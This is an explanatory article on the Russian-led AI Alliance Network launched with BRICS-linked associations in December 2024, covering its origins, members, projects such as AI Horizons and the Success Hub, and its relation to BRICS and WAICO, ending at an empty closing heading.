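# Putin's BRICS AI alliance: the AI Alliance Network and the challenge to Western dominance of AI

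## What did Putin propose in December 2024, and why?

The AI Alliance Network is an international body of AI associations and research institutes with a Russian-run secretariat. It began in Moscow on 11 December 2024, when representatives of associations from most BRICS countries and several others signed a founding memorandum in front of Vladimir Putin, Russia's president. Putin had announced the alliance in a speech earlier in the session. The signatories were associations, not states, and the network is not a treaty organisation, so headlines about Russia teaming up with BRICS were misleading on this point.

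### The organisations behind it

BRICS is a group of states named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Brazil, Russia, India and China founded it in 2006, according to the Bank of Russia's *BRICS*, and South Africa joined in December 2010. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined on 1 January 2024, giving the group nine members at the time of the Moscow launch. Indonesia became the tenth in January 2025, and Saudi Arabia has the status of an invited country. The group has no founding treaty. The chair rotates among members each calendar year, and all decisions require consensus, so any one government can block a joint project.

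Russia held the BRICS chair in 2024 and made science and advanced technology a priority, but the group's technology plans have a patchy record. *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too*, in World Politics Review, describes a proposed undersea cable that would have bypassed the United States and Europe, and talk of a separate BRICS internet. Neither materialised. A network of associations had the practical advantage that no foreign ministry had to agree to it.

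Sberbank, or Sber, is Russia's largest bank and is state-owned. A Reuters report in Aaj's *Putin says West cannot have AI monopoly* (2023) describes it as once a staid Soviet savings bank where people queued for hours to pay bills. Its chief executive, German Gref, has since pushed it into AI, cloud services and smart devices, and it develops the GigaChat language models. Gref told Putin in June 2023 that the bank was making about $3 billion a year from $1 billion of AI investments, but this is his own claim.

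Sberbank also runs AI Journey, an annual AI conference in Moscow where Putin regularly speaks. At the 2019 conference the largest Russian technology companies founded an industry association, AI Alliance Russia. By Gref's count in the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), a transcript of the launch session, the association had over 800 member companies five years later, all of them signatories of its code of AI ethics. The chairman of its supervisory board, Alexander Vedyakhin, is also Gref's first deputy at the bank, so an initiative of AI Alliance Russia is in practice hard to tell from an initiative of Sberbank. (The AI Alliance that IBM and Meta founded in 2023 has nothing to do with either the Russian association or the network.)

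### From "ruler of the world" to Kazan

Putin was describing AI as a source of state power by 1 September 2017, when he told students that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". He was speaking on the first day of the Russian school year, at an open lesson in the Yaroslavl region about choosing a career. Organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Less famously, he also said it was "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how with others, as the Associated Press reported in *Putin* (2017). He was therefore already warning about a monopoly and offering to share Russian technology seven years before the network.

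Putin repeated the worry more sharply at AI Journey on 24 November 2023. "Monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia is unacceptable, dangerous and impermissible," he said, in the translation in TASS's *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin*. He was objecting to foreign systems dominating the Russian market. The Associated Press, in *Putin to boost AI work in Russia to fight a Western monopoly* (2023), and Reuters, in *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), both paraphrased this as a warning against a Western monopoly on AI in general, and the headline from TASS, a Russian state agency, was similarly broad. That is a reasonable reading of the whole speech, but it is broader than the quoted sentence.

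The argument behind the complaint was about culture. In the summary that the independent Russian outlet Meduza published as *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023), Putin argued that an algorithm given a task and only English-language data may work as if Russian science, music and literature did not exist. He called this "cancellation" and added that the same thing could happen to other cultures, which makes it an argument for partners abroad as well as for a Russian chatbot. He drew the link himself in the same speech, proposing that BRICS discuss rules for AI, similar to the international rules for nuclear technology, while Russia held the chair in 2024. He said the technological world of the future "must be multipolar", according to Sputnik's *Putin Proposes Dialogue on Using Russia's AI Know-How Within BRICS* (2023).

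Putin made the same point again a year later, on 7 November 2024. *Russia Must Develop Its Own Sovereign Artificial Intelligence, Says Putin* (www1.ru, 2024) quotes him as saying that most AI platforms come from abroad "and they shape the worldview". He therefore wanted Russia to develop sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers.

Building AI became much harder for Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments used sanctions to restrict its access to the technology it needed for the war, and the major chip makers stopped exporting to Russia. *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says* (Bryanski, 2024), the Reuters report of the launch, described this as "sorely limiting" Russia's AI ambitions. Gref had acknowledged in 2023 that graphics processing units, the chips on which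 companies train and run large models, were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. The restrictions gave Russia an obvious reason to look for partners, though Putin didn't cite them as one. In the December speech he said only that they "push us to look for new solutions" and that Russian companies were finding them.

The idea of a BRICS AI alliance surfaced in October 2024. On 18 October, after a session of the BRICS Business Forum, Putin toured an exhibition by the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), Russia's sovereign wealth fund. According to the Kremlin's *Visit to Russian Direct Investment Fund's AI exhibition* (2024), the fund had suggested an AI alliance to secure "leading positions of BRICS states", and key participants in the BRICS Business Council already supported it. Days later, Putin himself proposed an alliance at the BRICS summit in Kazan, but his stated purpose was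 to regulate the technology and prevent its illegal use, with the Russian companies' code of ethics as an example, according to The Herald's *Key takeaways from Putin's BRICS address*.

The claim in some accounts that someone presented the idea to Putin at Kazan is about a different alliance. *Russia announces BRICS+AI alliance*, published by Global Village Space, makes the claim about a group of more than 20 companies from Russia, China, India, Brazil, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. RDIF's chief executive, Kirill Dmitriev, also announced that group at AI Journey on 11 December. Sberbank's network consists of associations, not companies. The two are somewhat connected, since Gref described RDIF as a partner within AI Alliance Russia, but it is unclear how much the fund's October suggestion contributed to the network.

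### The speech of 11 December

Most of the speech was about Russia. Putin praised the latest Russian models, told regional governments to use generative AI in their services, and said that AI should strengthen the country's defence capability. He also spent some time on a Sberbank model that was sorting the public's questions for his year-end call-in programme. The international part came mainly towards the end.

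The phrase "worldview sovereignty" links the domestic and foreign parts. Putin argued that humans still set most of the principles on which algorithms work, and that those humans have their own values, language, history and national interests. In his view, a country that wants to determine its own future must therefore create the technology itself, "in collaboration with those who are willing to work". But if every country needs AI based on its own worldview, it is not obvious what an alliance of such countries would build together.

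Insofar as Putin had an answer, it was to offer countries of the "Global South and East" advice and technical assistance with AI. In return, Russia hoped to borrow its partners' achievements through joint projects with equal access to knowledge and technology. It was also ready to help create generative models in languages other than Russian. He said the algorithms should be "clear, open, and unbiased", and developers should take account of each civilisation's history and traditions. In this vision, the partners would share methods and expertise, and each would end up with its own model.

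He also wanted Russians to be "equal participants" in the global race to create strong AI, by which he meant technologies that surpass humans in key activities. That was ambitious, given that a ranking by the British firm Tortoise Media, cited in Bryanski's report, put Russia 31st of 83 countries in AI, well behind India and Brazil as well as the United States and China. Putin invited scientists from around the world to join Russian research, and proposed an international foresight session in Russia where researchers would discuss where AI was heading, what risks it posed and where they might work together.

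Putin spoke about the alliance itself in three sentences at the end. He said he was confident that an alliance of national AI associations and development institutions, from BRICS and "other interested states", would boost this cooperation. He said it would launch that day, and he hoped that new foreign participants, including heads of state, would attend. He did not mention a budget, a joint model or shared data centres.

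### The signing and the stated purposes

A panel discussion followed, with speakers from Dubai, Shanghai, India and Russia. Gref then told Putin that 15 associations in the hall had agreed to the memorandum and that 13 representatives were ready to sign it that day. The signing ceremony took place there and then. TASS reported in *Russia's Alliance for Artificial Intelligence joins international AI-alliance* that Sber's press service had given a larger number the same day, 18 associations from 15 countries. Some countries probably supplied more than one association, and some bodies may have joined without signing in the hall.

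In the Kremlin's English version, Putin congratulated the signatories on "this alliance treaty". TASS translated the same remark as "alliance agreement", which is more accurate because the arrangement doesn't commit governments to anything. UNIDO's *AI Alliance Network*, a profile on a United Nations site for industrial AI, describes the network as an "informal voluntary network and community" for exchanging views and expertise. The network's *Letter of Intent to Join the AI Aliance Network* (2025), the form for prospective members, is explicitly non-binding. Applicants sign a declaration of accession later, once the founding members have approved them.

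Sberbank said the network was meant to support joint research on AI and joint work on regulation, and to give members opportunities to sell AI products in one another's markets. Vedyakhin spoke of common principles of regulation and ethics. At the ceremony, Gref emphasized the risks of fake content and of criminals who use AI to steal people's money through messaging apps. He wanted the large corporations that build foundation models to behave responsibly.

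Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, gave a more political account at the members' first meeting, at Sber's headquarters. He wanted datasets that reflect each country's culture, and AI products and agents that "will spread our common values", according to Capital Ethiopia's *Sber hosts first meeting of International AI Alliance* (2024). He also mentioned funding, but only to say that the foresight session would discuss how to select and fund research. At the same meeting, the members agreed that AI Alliance Russia would run the secretariat.

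Of the three purposes, market access most plainly serves the interests of the organiser, Sberbank. The bank has models to sell, and Western sanctions limit where it can sell them. Gref said during the panel that the bank and RDIF were trying to export Russian educational AI. Some later summaries list shared computing as a founding aim, but it appears in neither Putin's speech nor the purposes that Reuters and TASS reported from Sberbank that day.

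### Was it a challenge to the United States?

Reuters opened its report by describing Putin's plan as "a bid to challenge the dominance of the United States" in AI. In the Kremlin's transcript, Putin himself names neither the United States nor a Western monopoly. People who quote him as attacking a monopoly that day are using remarks from his 2023 speech.

The session came closest to the subject when Aakash Guglani, an Indian technology-policy specialist, complained that major corporations control web search, GPS and other sources of data, and said that a narrow group of companies should not decide children's future. Putin agreed that the use of AI in education should not be left to large corporations. Neither said which countries' corporations they meant, though they were probably referring to Western ones.

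Still, Reuters had grounds for its reading. Seven weeks earlier, closing the Kazan summit, Putin had praised BRICS as a counterbalance to the West's "perverse methods", as the Associated Press reported in *Putin ends BRICS summit that sought to expand Russia's global clout* (2024). Dmitriev, announcing the RDIF alliance at the same December conference as Putin's proposal, said that many Western countries were trying to limit BRICS access to AI. Promoters of the network's foresight project later complained, in Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future*, that the "dominant influence of Western academic communities" had set the agenda for AI and left many nations behind.

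Resentment of Western dominance was clearly part of the motive. It is much less certain that Putin meant to challenge American leadership in AI, because his statements from 2023 and 2024 are mostly about who supplies the AI that Russians use and whose values it reflects. A network for research contacts, sales and talks on regulation suits that narrower aim. It would have been a very weak plan for overtaking the United States, and Putin did not present it as one.

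## Who belongs to the network, and what has it done?

"BRICS AI alliance" is a loose description of the network's membership. Sber named 14 founding countries: Azerbaijan, Belarus, Brazil, Chile, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Morocco, Russia, Serbia and South Africa. Seven of these belonged to BRICS at the time, and Indonesia joined the group a month later. The other six are not members. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are BRICS members, had no association on the founding list. Eleven months later, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, was still negotiating with organisations there, according to his interview in Khaleej Times' *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025).

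### The members

The network's members are hard to identify. Sber's announcements give totals and lists of countries, but rarely the names of the associations. Apart from the Russian founder, only two bodies can be linked by name to the network with reasonable confidence.

The Russian member, AI Alliance Russia, is an industry association founded by the country's largest technology companies, so it can fairly claim to speak for much of the Russian AI sector. (The 800 companies that Gref counted were probably signatories of its code of ethics, not members.) The Indonesian member, KORIKA, brings companies and researchers together under Indonesia's national AI strategy. Its name translates roughly as Artificial Intelligence Industry Research and Innovation Collaboration. InfoKomputer's *KORIKA hadiri AI Journey Conference 2024 dan BRICS AI Alliance* (2024), published before the launch, reported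 that KORIKA was sending its president, three member companies and a negotiator for the declaration to Moscow. The delegation also planned to meet Sberbank about AI for the financial sector. KORIKA hoped to gain access to technology and good practice, and its negotiator wanted to show off Indonesian work abroad. Sai University, a private university in India, joined in 2025 and is the only one of that year's new members named in Sber's publicity.

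Some of the foreign organisations that have signed the Russian AI code of ethics may also be members of the network. AI Alliance Russia's list of these signatories includes the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute and Azerbaijan's Center for Analysis and Coordination of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, both state bodies, as well as the Serbian Artificial Intelligence Association, the Chilean robotics association ACHIRO and an institute of the Belarusian academy of sciences. They come from founding countries and are the kind of organisation the network was recruiting, but signing the code doesn't make an organisation a member.

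The most serious gap in what is known about the network's membership is China, because no account names a Chinese member. Yanjing Liu, the Communist Party secretary of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, took part in a session on AI in the BRICS countries at AI Journey 2025, and Chinese researchers worked on the network's main study. Neither fact shows which Chinese association signed in 2024 or whether any large Chinese developer belongs to the network. Chinese organisers have also been building their own channels, including a "BRICS AI Industry Collaboration Network" that started at a Shanghai event in July 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation*, 2025). Despite the similar name, it is separate from the Russian network.

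In India, Sai University represents only itself, not an industry. The Digital India Foundation, a policy think tank, has signed the code of ethics, but the Indian association that joined the network in 2024 remains unidentified. Of the three countries, Brazil's membership is the least clear. Brazil appears in the lists of founding countries and of countries that contributed researchers, but no Brazilian organisation is named. Until Sber publishes the names, outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese, Indian and Brazilian members represent a large part of their countries' AI sectors or almost none.

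Vedyakhin has said the founding associations together have more than 7,000 "partners". He did not define the word, and a few big associations could account for most of the total.

The membership counts conflict less than they seem to. On launch day, TASS reported Sber's count of 18 associations from 15 countries, including Tunisia. Capital Ethiopia's account of the first members' meeting lists 14 countries, without Tunisia, and in November 2025 Vedyakhin mentioned Tunisia among the Arab countries he still hoped to bring in. If one Tunisian association dropped out, that would leave 17 associations from 14 countries, the figure given in AI Alliance Russia's *The International AI Alliance is holding a series of foresight sessions* (2025), from June, and in Vedyakhin's interview of 11 November. Gref counted 15 associations at the signing, probably because only 15 had sent someone to Moscow.

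Eleven new members joined at the network's second meeting, ten days after the interview, bringing the total to 28 organisations from 21 countries. They came from 11 countries, but the number of countries rose by only seven, so four of the new members must have come from countries that already had a member, as Sai University did. The change from "associations" to "organisations" also reflects a broader membership. In its 2025 letter of intent for applicants, the AI Alliance Network mentions research institutes and IT companies alongside AI communities. The coverage of AI Journey in November 2026 contains no newer total.

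### Who runs it and who pays

Sberbank's people hold the network's key posts. The members gave the secretariat to AI Alliance Russia and elected Andrey Neznamov, who led the Russian association's work on international cooperation, as secretary general. Neznamov is also a managing director at Sberbank, where he heads the centre for human-centred AI.

Vedyakhin is the network's most frequent spokesman, but the supervisory board he chairs belongs to the Russian association. It isn't clear that the network has a supervisory board of its own. His position is easy to mistake because TASS called him chairman of "the alliance's" supervisory board in a report about both groups.

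The founding members' one real power is to approve or reject new applicants. The letter of intent assigns management to the Russian side only for 2024 and 2025, so another country could have taken over after that, but there is no sign that one did. In November 2026 Vedyakhin was still announcing the network's priorities.

The network also has ties to the Russian state. A Russian deputy prime minister and the foreign ministry's deputy negotiator for BRICS spoke at the first meeting, as did an adviser from the office of the UN's technology envoy. That is a lot of officials for an informal community of associations, but their presence did not commit any government to act.

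No budget, membership fee or list of contributions is publicly known. Sberbank provides the staff and the conference where the members meet, so it presumably pays for most of the routine work. It is less clear who paid for the network's largest project.

### AI Horizons

That project is AI Horizons, the foresight study that Putin had proposed in his speech. Vedyakhin says that "we lead" it, meaning AI Alliance Russia. But the association announced in June 2025 that the Russian government was conducting the study through SAPFIR, a state agency that supports AI research, and that the network was participating. By that account, it was a Russian government project for which the network supplied foreign researchers and places to meet, and the government probably paid much of the cost.

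For the report, researchers met in "strategic sessions", workshops attached to technology and business events in Russia and abroad, and the organisers interviewed leading AI experts at length. Sber's final count was 21 sessions, 32 interviews and over 270 contributing researchers from 36 countries. On 11 November 2025, Vedyakhin had given lower figures of nine sessions, in Morocco, the UAE, China, Serbia, Russia, Pakistan, Belarus and Uzbekistan, and more than 200 scientists from 25 countries. The organisers are unlikely to have held another 12 sessions in the ten days before they presented the report. The larger number probably includes events that Vedyakhin left out, but Sber hasn't explained the difference.

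All of these figures come from Sber, even where they seem to have several independent sources. Gulf News labels *AI Alliance Network expands globally with launch of landmark report* (2025) as partner content, and The Jakarta Post's creative desk produced *The second AI Alliance Network Meeting highlights major wins, signals broader expansion* (2025) with AI Journey. Arab News published the same numbers and much the same quotations. Arab News and Gulf News both reverse the name of Ajith Abraham, an Indian professor, which suggests that they worked from one press release. Abraham's praise for the study is not independent either, since he is vice chancellor of Sai University, the new member.

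Researchers from Russia, China, India, Serbia and Vietnam presented the final report in Moscow in November 2025, and it came out in Russian, English and Chinese. Vedyakhin had said it would cover artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) and when it might arrive, the evolution of AI agents, methods for explaining how models reach their decisions, safety technologies, and the effects of AI on society and the economy. The articles promoting the report focus on how many countries took part and give none of its conclusions, not even a date for general intelligence.

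The study usefully included contributors from Ethiopia, Cuba, Uzbekistan and Vietnam, whom Western forecasting exercises often miss. It also had Italian, Spanish and Portuguese contributors, so it wasn't purely non-Western. But workshops and interviews produce a collection of opinions, and it's difficult to judge how good the forecasts are without knowing how the organisers chose the experts or handled disagreement.

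AI Horizons is little more than a start on the joint research that the network was founded to do. It was meant to identify priorities and open a discussion of funding, but no common research fund has appeared since. There is also no sign that the members have trained a model together or that they share a data centre.

### The Success Hub and the business forums

The network has also tried to spread practical knowledge. On 20 November 2025, at AI Journey, Sber and the Russian centre of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, launched the BRICS+ AI Success Hub, an online collection of examples of organisations using AI. Igor Kozhin, who heads the centre, said companies could use it to compare solutions and adapt them to local conditions. He thought it would be most useful to small and medium-sized businesses, which often don't know what others have tried (UNIDO Center in Russia, *Sber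 and UNIDO launch an international platform for sharing AI cases*, 2025).

A year later the hub held about 80 verified cases from nearly 30 countries, or fewer than three per country on average, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Sber Highlights the Role of International Cooperation in AI Development*, which summarises a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. That is a respectable number of countries for a first year, but a small number of cases. Vedyakhin said in 2025 that a casebook of Russian AI applications drew on over 600 cases from Russia and elsewhere. There are no figures on how many companies have used the hub or copied anything from it.

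Sber presented the hub at the second of three BRICS+ business forums on AI. The forums are sessions at larger Russian events, one at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in 2025 and the others at AI Journey in 2025 and 2026. They give Sber a regular chance to show its products and plans to foreign visitors. At the latest forum, Vedyakhin set out 12 requirements for technological sovereignty in AI, and the head of the BRICS Business Council's Russian chapter talked about using AI to find suppliers, check documents and plan deliveries. The forums have produced no contracts or joint investments apart from one small transaction, which Sber publicised at AI Journey 2026.

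### A deal between two AI agents

In that transaction, an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task with some independence, negotiated for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro. It bought 100 tonnes of an ore-processing reagent from an Indian supplier for over 30 million rupees. *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (Chugueva, 2026) named the supplier as Pharcos and put the price at about $322,596. The Russian agent used Sber's GigaChat, and the Indian agent used BharatGPT, from the Indian company CoRover.ai.

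The fullest account is *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026), by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, which based it on Sber's press release. The buyer's agent asked the supplier's agent for a commercial offer, and the two settled the price, the quantity and the other terms of delivery. Each agent was verified and could act only within the authority its company had given it. Bank identification and a digital signature let both sides check who was negotiating and on whose behalf. PhosAgro's agent worked inside GigaNetwork, a system Sber built for deals between agents.

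Vedyakhin argued that Russia and India can already settle payments in their own currencies, and that small exporters struggle earlier, when finding a partner and agreeing on terms. That's a sensible use for agents. It also shows that a Russian and an Indian system can work together while each side keeps its own model, which fits Putin's idea of cooperation between countries that each want sovereign AI.

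But a single purchase at a trade show is weak evidence. There is no public information on how much the companies' staff arranged beforehand, how wide the agents' limits were, or whether the price was good. Sber called it the first such deal between Russian and Indian companies, but has not presented it as a project of the network. The participants were Sber, PhosAgro, CoRover.ai and the supplier.

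It is also weak evidence of market access, another of the founding purposes. A Russian buyer imported an Indian chemical, and neither company is known to have bought the other country's AI. Vedyakhin told Khaleej Times that exporting Russian AI to BRICS markets was "achievable and strategically imperative", and said that Sber would need to adapt its products to local languages and laws and work with local companies. A year later he still described the prospects as promising, but gave no sales figures to show what members had gained from one another's markets.

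### Common rules

The network has done least on regulation. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Vedyakhin Assesses Prospects for Exporting Russian AI Solutions to BRICS Countries* reported in November 2026 that harmonising standards and regulation within BRICS was a subject for discussion at that month's conference. It had been on the agenda since the network's launch two years earlier. The network has not produced a binding standard and, as an informal community with no power over its members, could hardly impose one.

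The network's closest thing to a common text is AI Alliance Russia's code of ethics, which Russian companies wrote before the network existed. At the Global Digital Forum in 2025, 33 organisations from 22 countries signed it, bringing the total to more than 900 signatories, over 80 of them foreign, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). Neznamov called this proof of "global demand for ethical standards in AI".

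The network's organisers have managed to spread only one set of rules abroad. Joining is voluntary, and roughly nine in ten signatories are Russian. The foreign signatories include serious institutions, such as Ethiopia's AI institute and the University of Lisbon's law school, but also an events management company and an association of electric vehicle drivers. China, which has the most advanced AI in BRICS, isn't among the foreign jurisdictions listed.

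## How has the plan developed, and how does it fit with other AI bodies?

Around New Year 2025, within weeks of launching the network, Putin ordered Russian institutions to cooperate with China on AI. Inside Telecom's *Moscow, Sidelined by West, Seeks AI Alliance with Beijing, BRICS* reports that the order went to the government and the "central bank", but the bank was almost certainly Sberbank, which, unlike the central bank, develops AI models. It also describes a plan to pool Russian algorithms with Chinese data and manufacturing. This overstates the order, which told Russian institutions to seek cooperation but did not commit China to anything.

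### Harmonising laws

Putin next proposed, at AI Journey on 19 November 2025, that Russia and its partners harmonise their laws on the use of AI, according to TASS's *Russia proposes partner countries harmonize their AI legislation*. They would do this through bilateral agreements, BRICS, the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU, a trade bloc of Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security and economic group that includes China and India). Putin also wanted to use successful practices collected "on the BRICS platform", by which he probably meant the Success Hub that Sber launched the next day.

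Associations can't pass laws, so governments had to do this. The EAEU is the best suited of the groups because it has a founding treaty and a commission whose decisions bind its members in areas such as customs and product standards, whereas BRICS has neither.

In the same speech, Putin called for a national task force to coordinate Russia's work on its own generative models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," he said (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). He made no exception in that sentence for models from friendly countries such as China. He may have proposed shared laws because they are easier to reconcile with this position than shared models.

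### The alliance announced in Astana

Putin spoke of an AI alliance again on 28 May 2026, at the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana, Kazakhstan. He said Russia had established a global alliance for cooperation on AI and proposed a high-level meeting on the subject in Russia in 2027, according to Samaa TV's *Putin sees AI as key battleground for global economic leadership*. The Russian state broadcaster RT treated the alliance as news in *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026).

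It was most likely the existing network. Both reports say the alliance had already been founded, and RT describes an alliance of scientific, academic and business communities, which fits the network better than RDIF's group of companies. The Eurasian Economic Commission's *Outcomes of 5th Eurasian Economic Forum* (2026) lists 15 documents signed at the forum, and none of them founds an alliance. The list doesn't settle the matter, because it also omits a joint statement on AI that the EAEU leaders signed in Astana. But it would be odd to found a second alliance of this kind without a signing ceremony or any named members.

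The new part of the plan was the 2027 meeting, which, according to RT, would cover sovereign models, connected computing and energy infrastructure, and ways to adapt AI to local needs. Putin hadn't mentioned shared infrastructure when he launched the network. In Astana he presented Russia's nuclear, hydroelectric and conventional power as an advantage in running large data centres, so he may intend energy to be Russia's contribution. "High-level" could mean presidents or ministers, either of which would make the meeting more senior than a gathering of associations.

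Other leaders at the forum had more concrete ideas, which The Astana Times' *President Tokayev Calls for AI-Driven Integration at Eurasian Economic Forum* describes:

- Sadyr Japarov of Kyrgyzstan wanted the EAEU countries to develop joint models and build common data centres.
- Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus proposed a common space for industrial and consumer data, where members could securely exchange information for training AI. He also wanted shared software for businesses that would not depend on outside suppliers, and common standards for certifying AI.
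- Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who held the chair, wanted to use AI to speed up customs and forecast the movement of cargo. He also suggested that members recognise one another's digital signatures.

Tokayev's last idea is the least exciting but perhaps the most useful, because deals like the one between the Russian and Indian agents would be hard to repeat at scale if each country rejected the other's signatures.

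The joint statement on the responsible development of AI, which Tokayev had suggested in December 2025, was much milder than these proposals. Its aim was to strengthen cooperation and exchange good practice, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Eurasian Intergovernmental Council Meeting Held in Cholpon-Ata*. The leaders chose a statement over a common law even in the group with the strongest legal powers.

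### The BRICS summit and the "AI sovereignty platform"

By September 2026, Putin was backing a Chinese plan as well as his own. On 3 September he told the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok that "we welcomed the initiative" of Xi Jinping, China's president, to unite the world's efforts to master AI and prevent its risks, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. He was probably referring to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), since Russia had signed its founding agreement seven weeks earlier. He said at the same session that countries should combine technological sovereignty with international cooperation, according to the legal news agency RAPSI.

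India hosted the BRICS summit the following week. On 11 September, Putin said Russia had given the "green light" to large-scale innovations using AI, autonomous systems and digital platforms, and that these relied mainly on Russian technology and the work of BRICS partners, according to RT. This was a change of emphasis from his warning about foreign systems ten months earlier, though he didn't say which partners' technology Russia was using. At the summit session the next day, he praised the group's "enormous" intellectual and technological potential and Xi called BRICS an influential platform for developing countries, according to RT, but neither remark amounts to a plan.

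Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank made the more specific proposal, a BRICS "AI sovereignty platform", at a BRICS business forum held during Innoprom India, an industrial exhibition. The Nizhny Novgorod news site V gorode N reported his speech on 14 September. Vedyakhin argued that relying on a few foreign suppliers of models is risky, but that a country with its own model also needs computing infrastructure, data, specialists and regulation, and that few countries can produce all of these alone. On the platform, countries would exchange proven methods, share some of their AI infrastructure and develop missing technologies together.

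In 2024, Putin left open the question of what countries that each want their own AI would build together. Vedyakhin has given the best answer from the Russian side. He says that countries have different strengths, so one might supply data and specialists and another infrastructure or models, which makes cooperation a way to achieve sovereignty.

The weakness is that a country that relies on a partner for its infrastructure still depends on that partner. The platform might spread the dependence among several friendly states, which is better than having one supplier, but any of them could withdraw. A serious version would need contracts or treaties that made withdrawal difficult, and Vedyakhin proposed none. He also did not say who would pay, or how the platform would relate to the network, which already exists to exchange experience.

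At the AI Journey conference in November, he named a smaller project as a priority of the network, a shared space for exchanging examples of AI use, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. The Success Hub already serves this purpose. The 12 requirements for technological sovereignty he presented at the same conference included energy, computing, investment and international cooperation, but listing them falls well short of building a shared data centre.

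### Shenzhen and AI Journey 2026

Putin also offered Russian AI outside BRICS. According to RT, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that Russia was ready to share its skills in AI and digital services with partners in the region, on terms that would protect their sovereignty and data. APEC's members include the United States and Japan, so this was a much wider audience than the "Global South and East" he had addressed in 2024. The offer suggests that he regards BRICS as one market among several for Russian AI.

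Later that day, after a meeting with Xi and Donald Trump, Putin said Russia had a "global advantage" in AI. RT reported the claim in a single sentence and gave no grounds for it. The claim is very hard to reconcile with Russia's low place in the ranking Reuters cited when the network began.

A week later Putin returned to AI Journey, this time with Tokayev. The two presidents had talked in the Kremlin until well past midnight, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). In 2024 Putin had hoped that heads of state would join the alliance's discussions, so Tokayev's visit was a modest success. But Kazakhstan wasn't one of the network's founding countries, and it has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI infrastructure and supply chains, so Tokayev evidently sees no need to choose between Russia and the US on AI.

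The speech was mostly about Russia. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for China's Xinhua agency based on the Kremlin's website, describes an update of the national AI strategy to 2036 and four measures to support Russian models. Putin wanted to digitise more reliable data for training, have mobile devices in Russia offer a choice of AI models that includes Russian ones, make it easier to adopt and invest in Russian models, and use AI more in research. He also proposed public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly, and rules on what AI agents may not do without human control.

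Xinhua's and Kommersant's accounts of the speech don't mention the network, and neither do the many headlines about the speech in the business daily Vedomosti. Putin may have referred to the network briefly, but it wasn't a main theme. He instead reminded the audience that he had said long ago that AI's leaders would rule the world. He added that Russia must never be in a position where someone outside can press a button and "everything stops working", according to the news site Infox. Taken literally, that would rule out the heavier kinds of sharing that Vedyakhin had proposed in India.

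### What the BRICS governments have agreed

The BRICS governments had started discussing AI before the network existed. At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, Xi said the members had agreed to set up an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. He wanted it to help them develop frameworks and standards for governing AI, though only the governments could adopt them.

The BRICS countries' main common text on AI is the leaders' statement on the global governance of AI, from the Rio de Janeiro summit of July 2025. The leaders said governance should have the United Nations at its core, respect national regulations and meet the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South. They also called for help to build developing countries' skills, limits on excessive data collection, and ways to pay fairly for material that AI companies use.

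The statement carries more political authority than anything the network has published, because presidents and prime ministers endorsed it. But it is not a treaty and contains no penalties, and because it respects national regulations, each government can keep its own rules. Four months later, Putin proposed harmonising legislation, which would mean members giving up some of that freedom.

### WAICO

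WAICO is the most formal of these bodies. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Russia, China and more than 25 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). Digital development minister Maksut Shadayev signed for Russia, and foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China.

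The organisation deals only with civilian AI. This makes it easier for military rivals to join, but it excludes the military uses that Putin has said he wants for Russia. Members try to reach consensus before voting. Each has one vote, so a small African state has the same formal voting power as China, but members that prefer consensus will probably avoid outvoting the country that proposed the organisation.

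Sputnik named only Russia and China among the signatories. It matters whether the other large BRICS members join, particularly India, because it belongs to Pax Silica. If several stay out, WAICO can't serve as the legal arm of BRICS, and Russia will have to pursue common rules in more than one place.

| | The network | BRICS | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | AI associations, institutes and companies | States | States |
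| What it can decide | New members and joint projects; nothing that binds a government | Political statements, by consensus | Matters of civilian AI, by consensus first, with one vote each |
| Who leads | AI Alliance Russia and, in practice, Sberbank | A chair that changes every year | China proposed it and hosted the signing |

Russia leads only the network, which has the least authority of the three. The network is still useful because companies and researchers need contacts that ministries are bad at arranging. But governments that want a say in international rules now have a better forum, which Russia itself has joined.

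### More voice, or more Chinese influence?

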